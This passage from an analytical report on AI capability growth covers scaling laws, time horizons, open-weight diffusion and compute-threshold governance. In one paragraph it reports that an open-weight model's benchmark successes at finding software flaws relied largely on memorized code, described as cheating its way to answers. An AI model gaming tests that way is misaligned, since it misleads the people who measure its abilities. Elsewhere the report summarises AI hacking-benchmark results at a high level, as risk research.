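The bounded function behaves much like a threshold, with almost all of the increase coming between 1,000 and 100,000 times subsistence. The logarithmic function has strongly diminishing returns, but it eventually produces the higher hazard because it never stops rising. Extinction is certain in the long run under both functions because neither hazard returns to zero.

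When consumption grows steadily, log *C* rises linearly, so the cumulative logarithmic hazard grows with the square of time. If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at rate *g*, Growiec and Prettner calculate that humanity survives for an average of √(π/(2*εg*)) years. With an *ε* of 0.001, that is 177 years at 5 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent.

The effect of faster growth on risk here depends on whether you compare economies at the same date or at the same level of consumption. At the same date, faster growth appears more dangerous, in contrast to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. Over 50 years, the chance of extinction is 6 percent at 5 percent growth and 31 percent at 30 percent growth. But by the time consumption has risen 1,000-fold, the chance is 38 percent at the slower rate and 8 percent at the faster one, because the faster economy gets there in 23 years instead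 of 138. Getting there sooner improves long-run survival only if the risk then falls.

In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, the AI's goals are fixed before anyone recognises the danger, so it never gives up consumption to reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a richer society would give up consumption to do this. Both papers link hazard to economic activity, but they reach opposite conclusions about growth, largely because of this difference.

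How much risk is acceptable depends even more on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Growiec and Prettner measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is above 1, even unlimited consumption can add only a limited amount of well-being. They consider 1.5 realistic. With 30 percent growth and future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the government would accept a hazard of at most 0.009 percent a year at a coefficient of 1.5, compared with 1.7 percent at a coefficient of 1, almost 200 times as much.

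With the logarithmic hazard and a coefficient of 1.5, the AI scenario would be acceptable only if *ε* were extremely close to zero. Diminishing returns in the hazard function do not make the risk acceptable, because the benefits of further growth also diminish.

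## Measurements of what more compute buys

The hazard models above take capability, or a stand-in for it, as given. The effect of compute on capability is easier to measure, because developers can train models of several sizes and give them all the same tests. Among models built with the same methods, doubling the time horizon has taken roughly 4.6 times the training compute. But developers have also been improving their algorithms and using more compute to run their models, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each.

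### Training loss and the cost of halving it

A scaling law relates the compute used in training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute *C*, average each model's loss over text it has not seen, and look for a curve of the form

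*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

The floor *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which forms a straight line with slope −*α* when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Fitting the law means finding the values of *E*, *A* and *α* that bring this line closest to the measured points.

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers published an influential fit for language models, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Ord argues that charts of this kind make it hard to see how much more compute each improvement takes. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, even though the line looks like steady progress. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would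 expect that from 70 times the resources. Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Developers could afford several such increases, and the value of a better model might rise much faster than its test scores.

The millionfold figure depends partly on whether loss is measured from zero or from a floor that more compute cannot reduce. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model included such a floor in its fit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from that fit that halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about 90 times the compute, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.15. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's total loss is 2.7, using 90 times the compute halves the reducible part from 1.0 to 0.5 but lowers the total by only 19 percent. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the floor explains only part of the gap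 between 90 and a million.

Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step but don't change the pattern of diminishing returns. This may be too pessimistic, since past algorithmic improvements have saved the most compute in the largest training runs.

### Test scores and long tasks

Loss has no direct practical meaning, but a simple approximation connects it to test scores. If a model must get *T* tokens right in a row, and its reducible loss per token is *L*, it succeeds with probability *e*^(−*LT*). The table applies this formula to a model that starts with a score of about 2 percent and gets 90 times as much training compute at each step.

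| Training compute | Reducible loss | Score on a fixed test | Longest task at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 90 | 1/2 | 14% | 2 |
| 8,100 | 1/4 | 37% | 4 |
| 729,000 | 1/8 | 61% | 8 |
| 66 million | 1/16 | 78% | 16 |
| 5.9 billion | 1/32 | 88% | 32 |

The score rises by 12 points, then by 23 and 24, then by 17 and 10. Seen alone, the first three rows suggest increasing returns, while the last three suggest that scaling has nearly stopped working. Fogelson and colleagues use this argument to explain why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

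The usual reply to Ord's argument, illustrated in the last column, is that small gains per step compound over a long task. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the length of task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

This answers the complaint that accuracy barely improves, but the improvement still takes a lot of compute. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy means making a tenth as many errors. If halving the errors takes 90 times the compute, cutting them tenfold takes about 3 million times as much. At that rate, task length grows as compute to the power 0.15, so each extra operation adds less length than the one before. But as long as developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, the longest feasible task also grows by a constant factor every year. High costs therefore limit risk only if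 they stop developers from buying the compute.

### Whether steps fail independently

The step formula assumes the same chance of failure at every step of every task. If that were right, a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks of a given length should have both successes and failures on nearly every one of those tasks. METR normally gives each model six attempts per task, so this can be checked.

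Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts by one system at one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. This suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks, probably because some tasks contain a step that a given model nearly always gets wrong. The test covered whole attempts rather than single steps, so it does not show this cause directly.

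When errors cluster in certain kinds of task, average accuracy can badly understate how often a model completes a long one. Suppose a model gets 99.9 percent of steps right on half of all tasks and 98.1 percent on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. Applying the formula to that average gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing a 693-step task. The model would actually finish about a quarter of such tasks, because it would complete half of the kind it is good at and almost none of the others.

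Whether successes cluster on particular tasks also affects what an attacker gains by trying again. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50 percent chance, six attempts will succeed at least once 98 percent of the time. If the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, six attempts at the same task achieve no more than one. But in that case, an attack that works once will keep working on similar targets.

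Models can also correct their own mistakes. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99.9 percent. It can finish tasks ten times as long as a model with the same initial accuracy that doesn't correct its errors.

### The index and the time horizon in 2026

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models that do not reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of this period, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later.

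METR (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days for models released since 2023, which is growth of 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same recent period, or 4.6-fold a year, so revising the tasks raised the apparent yearly growth factor by half.

The two measures agree closely. At 5 ECI points per doubling, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days. However, both rely heavily on software and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they could share a bias.

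Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April and a 40 percent acceleration in the time horizon to October. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed an acceleration. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five code submissions and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of setting, but there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

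The newest time horizons are too imprecise to settle whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, double the previous leader's, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the tasks could do little to establish an upper limit on its time horizon.

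### Separating compute from algorithms

A chart of capability over time cannot isolate the effect of compute, because almost everything else improved at the same time. Suppose capability rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, capability rises by 1.13 units a year. A researcher who compared capability with training compute alone would find 1.73 units per tenfold increase, overstating the effect of compute by 73 percent. More years of data would not help separate the two effects if both inputs kept growing at the same steady rates.

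One way around this is to compare models that a developer built with the same methods but in different sizes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. This rose to 95 percent after a correction for the larger models having too little training text for their size.

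An exponent of 0.45 is three times the 0.15 from the token-by-token model and half the 0.9 obtained earlier by converting ECI points into time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons behind the 0.45 from benchmark scores, and they tested Llama on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The ECI conversion uses models from different dates, so the 0.9 may partly reflect improvements in how developers train models to carry out long tasks. The comparison within families is the better guide to the effect of compute alone, although it covers only two families of fairly old models.

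Returns may also fall at the top of the range. Epoch AI gives ECI scores of 115, 125 and 129 to the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta trained all three on the same text, so compute rose roughly in proportion to size. Scores rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the middle one, and by fewer than 5 from the middle one to the largest. Training the largest model on more text would probably have reduced this drop, and the scores are uncertain by several points.

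Once researchers have estimated how much progress came from compute, they can attribute the rest to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, but their 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects other published estimates, which range from 3 to 60. Over five years, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 243 if efficiency tripled each year, and by a factor of nearly 800 million if it grew 60-fold each year.

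### Inference compute

Bengio and colleagues find that developers increasingly get their gains from techniques applied after initial training, including greater use of inference compute.

Testing models without written reasoning helps to isolate what training contributes. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how difficult questions can be before models that must respond at once answer only half of them correctly. It measures difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needs. This limit rose from about 1 token for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 1,500 for GPT-5.5 in 2026, which corresponds to questions that take people about 3 minutes. Models have therefore improved a great deal even without written reasoning, but they still depend on it for long tasks.

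The simplest way to spend inference compute is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the share of problems solved after *k* attempts often follows

ln(share solved) = −*a* × *k*^(−*b*).

With illustrative values of 2.3 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, a model solves 10 percent of problems with one attempt, 32 percent with ten, 56 percent with a hundred and 75 percent with a thousand. The gains depend on a reliable way to check answers, and more attempts don't help on problems that the model can never solve.

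Returns on open-ended research have been poor so far. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and that the best two gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. At best, AI was cheaper than people up to a budget of about $3,300, beyond which people achieved more for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as AI agents quickly using up the easy improvements, after which further searching brings very little. Newer models may do better.

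Inference spending also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on one version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives average costs per task of $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable, so someone with a fixed budget could run Astra more than twice as often.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

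If compute has driven most of the progress, then slower growth in compute should slow progress down. Whitfill and colleagues work out by how much. They assume that the time horizon is a power law in effective training compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with compute for experiments in place of research labour. After an adjustment period, algorithmic efficiency then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the result is

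growth rate of the horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute,

where *γ* is the 0.45 from the model families. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute counts twice in this equation, because it trains larger models and also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, ten times the research compute eventually makes the horizon nearly eight times as long.

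Whitfill and colleagues estimate future compute from OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They project that a model with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task will then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. A model with an 80 percent chance would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

Delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months until the slowdown and every 14 months afterwards. A goal that needs one more doubling at that point is reached 7 months late, while one that needs six more is reached three and a half years late. The forecast is also sensitive to the flattening among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues let the exponent fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon increases from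 two years to seven.

The model's biggest assumption is that neither people nor AI can speed up algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI researchers could matter much more, but the model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption.

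Evidence from 2026 counts against that assumption, at least for one company. The equation predicts steady progress when compute grows steadily, but METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster than training compute, in which case the model would still explain part of the speedup, but METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research. The forecast is therefore better suited to showing how much a compute slowdown would delay progress, all else equal, than to predicting dates.

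### The choice of capability scale

Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record for estimated time horizon in two months. Measured in hours, that increase was as large as the gains from all earlier models combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was the same size as the step from 1 minute to 2. The data give no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

Comparisons with people have the same problem, because steady progress measured in standard deviations is accelerating progress measured in rank. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times the effective compute moves an AI system up by slightly more than one standard deviation among the members of a profession, while also allowing more and faster copies. In a profession of 2 million, the median member ranks 1,000,000th, and people one, two, three and four standard deviations higher rank about 300,000th, 50,000th,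 2,700th and 63rd. Each successive standard deviation therefore divides the rank by a larger number, about 3, then 6, 19 and 43.

Time horizons were meant to avoid this by using a unit that everyone understands, but equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes humans, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The same proportional increase in horizon therefore reflects a smaller gain in capability in that range than elsewhere. For example, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

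Changing the tests can matter as much as changing the units. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis then revised its tests twice within a week, and the lead shrank to two points and then to nothing. Epoch AI scores mathematics and software separately, and its two scores rank the same models in opposite orders.

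Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. Examples are that a new method reaches a given score with a third of the compute, that a model first passed a fixed test on a certain date, and that it took a certain amount of compute to do so. Claims that progress has sped up, slowed down or doubled also assume that a point at one level of the scale is equal to a point at another. The 90 percent acceleration in the ECI and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed both depend on this assumption. Some of the apparent change could come from newer benchmarks that separate strong models more sharply.

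The sensible scale for measuring risk depends on the harm. Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangers are mostly present once a model passes a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and further gains then add little. Other dangers, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious ceiling. Harm can rise even as the error rate falls. If each year a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much damage, expected harm grows by 50 percent a year.

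High benchmark scores also do not translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its models complete at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends had suggested. Whether a model's ability to carry out a harmful task tracks its benchmark scores or its performance at real work depends on the task. Breaking into a computer has a clear sign of success, as most benchmark problems do, while a long fraud against a wary victim depends on people and circumstances that no test suite contains.

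## Data on how fast capability spreads beyond the leading developers

Diminishing returns slow the leading developers most, because they already use the most compute. A developer with a small budget gains more from each additional operation than a leader does, so the gap between them can shrink. Dangerous capabilities can then reach more people. Suppose five developers can build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 0.5 percent a year. With 1,000 such developers, it is 63 percent, even if the best model has not improved.

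### Convergence under a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with someone who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They take the relation between compute and loss from the Chinchilla study. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, which gives both developers a reducible loss of 0.85. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit from this, but the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. After *t* years, the difference in loss is

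gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)),

where 3.92 is the yearly growth in effective compute on the fixed budget and 14 is the leader's. The table shows what this formula implies. The last two columns apply the earlier approximation for test scores to a task that requires ten correct tokens in a row.

| Years | Leader's spending | Reducible loss, $1,000 budget | Reducible loss, leader | Gap in loss | Score, $1,000 budget | Score, leader |
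|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 36% | 87% |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 70% | 98% |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps widening. By then the leader has little reducible loss left, while the shared improvements in hardware and algorithms still help the small developer a lot. The timing depends on the exponent. With the much smaller exponent from OpenAI's 2020 fit, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

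### From training loss to useful capability

Two models with a small difference in loss can still differ substantially in what they can do. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Like the gap in loss, the gap in scores opens and then closes, but it lasts longer for tasks that need several correct answers. The gap on the ten-token task in the table follows this pattern, peaking at about 52 percentage points around year nine, when the gap in loss has already halved.

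Scores on a fixed test converge partly because no model can score above the maximum. No model in the MMLU data scored above 80 percent, so the curve levels off there.

On a measure without a ceiling, the gap widens instead. Under the same approximation, the length of the longest task a model can finish in half of its attempts is inversely proportional to its reducible loss. After three years, the leader can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the small developer can. That ratio rises to 7 after ten years and 19 after fifteen, because the ratio between the two losses keeps growing even as the difference between them shrinks.

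Which of these measures matters for risk again depends on the harm. A better model elsewhere doesn't make a cheap one less useful for writing fraudulent emails, but where attackers and defenders compete directly, a small advantage may decide the outcome. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their conclusion may fail in such contests. They are also unsure whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data generated by other models, since these models are no longer learning to match a fixed body of human text. Developers now use these methods for much of the training of leading models.

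Gundlach and colleagues' data from real models are mixed. They compared the best available model with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and the gap on a harder version of MMLU closed quickly. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to develop. Large companies often make such models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. When Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The evidence that capable models are cheap to use is therefore better than the evidence that they are cheap to train.

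### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper compute and better algorithms. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what any given budget can achieve, so developers with the largest budgets move further ahead while access spreads.

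Suppose an actor has one hundredth of the compute that a leading developer used to reach some capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the actor's compute stays constant, the actor reaches the same capability when 3^*t* = 100, or after

*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the delay would be two years. If efficiency tripled each year and the actor's compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, the delay would be 1.8 years. Meanwhile, if the leader's compute grew 4.5-fold a year and it used the same algorithmic improvements, its effective compute would rise about 55,000-fold in 4.2 years.

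The delay gives society time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and argue that governments should require them to give warning. Defenders could also use the stronger models, for example to repair software before attackers with weaker models find the flaws. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. The delay also depends on every actor having to train its own model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who can afford to run the model can use it without training one.

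### The open-weight gap

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models catch up much faster than in the 4.2-year example. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one eleventh of a more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150. If efficiency only tripled each year, closing an elevenfold gap in compute would take 2.2 years.

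Distillation could explain part of the difference, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute it never paid for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, though several laboratories dispute it. Algorithms may also be improving faster than threefold a year, or the benchmarks may overstate the capability of open models.

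The most careful comparison for a dangerous capability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The overall gap of 4 to 7 months was narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

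The result for long attacks is less certain because AISI has fewer of them, and its networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated their ability. It also warned that open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

On at least one test, an open-weight model nearly matched the closed model Mythos Preview within months. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which ran the test, sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the security company Irregular also recorded its best result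 for an open-weight model with GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such scores. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in public software, code memorized from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also used memorized code, so it is unclear how much this distorts the measured gap between open and closed models.

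Other estimates differ in what they compare. Epoch AI uses its general index, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index.

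| Source | Date of estimate | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
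| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best US open model | 6 months |

The table shows no clear trend, and the gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make open models look closer than they are. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap could now widen. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has restricted their developers' access to rented chips and American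 companies have made distillation harder.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in capability. Mozilla found that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks three times as long. Faster progress at the frontier would then give defenders with closed models a larger advantage, but no more time before today's capabilities became public.

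### Small models on ordinary hardware

Many open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer, which limits who can use them privately, but smaller models are becoming more capable. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed results for more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models from a year or less before.

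Puri then estimated the computing power needed to repeat known campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates for every campaign. Hardware would therefore not stop such an attacker, but Puri assumed, rather than showed, that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the attacks to work. He acknowledges that this is not fully proven and that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

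Further diminishing returns at the frontier offer little protection against these harms, because an attacker needs only a fixed level of quality and the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

### Legal thresholds set in training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that President Trump revoked the order and that California's governor vetoed an early state bill with a compute threshold. California enacted a different law in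 2025 that also uses 10^26 and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26 as well.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to test. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure with the company that supplied the chips. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it don't burden small developers. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude guide to risk, and they would choose safeguards based on tests of the selected models rather than on compute. Estimates of expected harm would track risk more closely but are much harder to obtain.

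Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which outperforms BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters. However, parameter count does not measure compute, because a small model can use a great deal of compute if it trains on enough text.

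Epoch AI's estimates support Hooker's point more directly. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and the model scores 126 on the ECI. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as many operations and scores 148. The EU AI Act's compute threshold would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

This is a serious failure if the aim is to catch every model with a given capability. It matters less if the aim is to learn about new dangers early, because closed models trained with more compute had already reached Kimi K2.5's level. That early warning helps only if somebody acts on it before an open model catches up, which the estimates above suggest takes a few months.

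The two aims also require moving the threshold in opposite directions. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall threefold a year to keep covering a fixed capability. A capability that once took 10^25 operations would take 10^23 after 4.2 years. A threshold meant to keep covering only the leading models would instead have to rise 4.5-fold a year, in line with their compute. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of almost 2,500.

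Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that current models pose little risk, or the growing number of small developers above the threshold, as reasons to raise it. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with a risk index based on several measures. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but as the whole field improved, models with a given dangerous capability would no longer be covered.

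Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover small models and stop the harmful campaigns Puri studied would also stop much legitimate work. He found that ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems, take more compute than any of those campaigns.

### Inference compute and the thresholds

Legal thresholds count only training compute, so they miss whatever a model gains from extra inference compute. Ord (2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*) suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as about a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with almost 10^27, which is above both the European and American thresholds. A threshold that included inference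 would have to cover how people use a model, which regulators cannot know before its release.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship with the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses public benchmark results to estimate how much inference compute can replace training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 operations reached with 111,300 tokens. The paper estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute (about 25 times as much), which is almost exactly Ord's rate. However, these token counts imply about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

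The evidence against Ord's scenario is that extra inference compute can make up for less training compute only to a point. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute might therefore achieve much less than the rule of thumb implies. Ord also noted these plateaus but expected developers to raise them, and the useful number of tokens has grown on most benchmarks. The data are sparse and leave out the gains from repeated attempts, which could matter a good deal in hacking, where success is easy to check.

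Ord thought this shift could make publishing a model's weights less harmful, because anyone who downloads a model that needs a lot of inference compute to be dangerous must still pay to run it. At the prices AISI collected, that expense offers little protection against cyberattacks. One long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models.

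Developers can also use inference compute to create training data. They let a model work on problems at length, train a new model to give the best answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. The final model could be much more capable than its initial training compute suggests, without its users needing extra inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla considers this the greater threat to the thresholds. Public data do not show whether developers are repeating this cycle, but its costs are falling quickly. The median estimate is that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 73 each year, though the figure varies enormously with the method.

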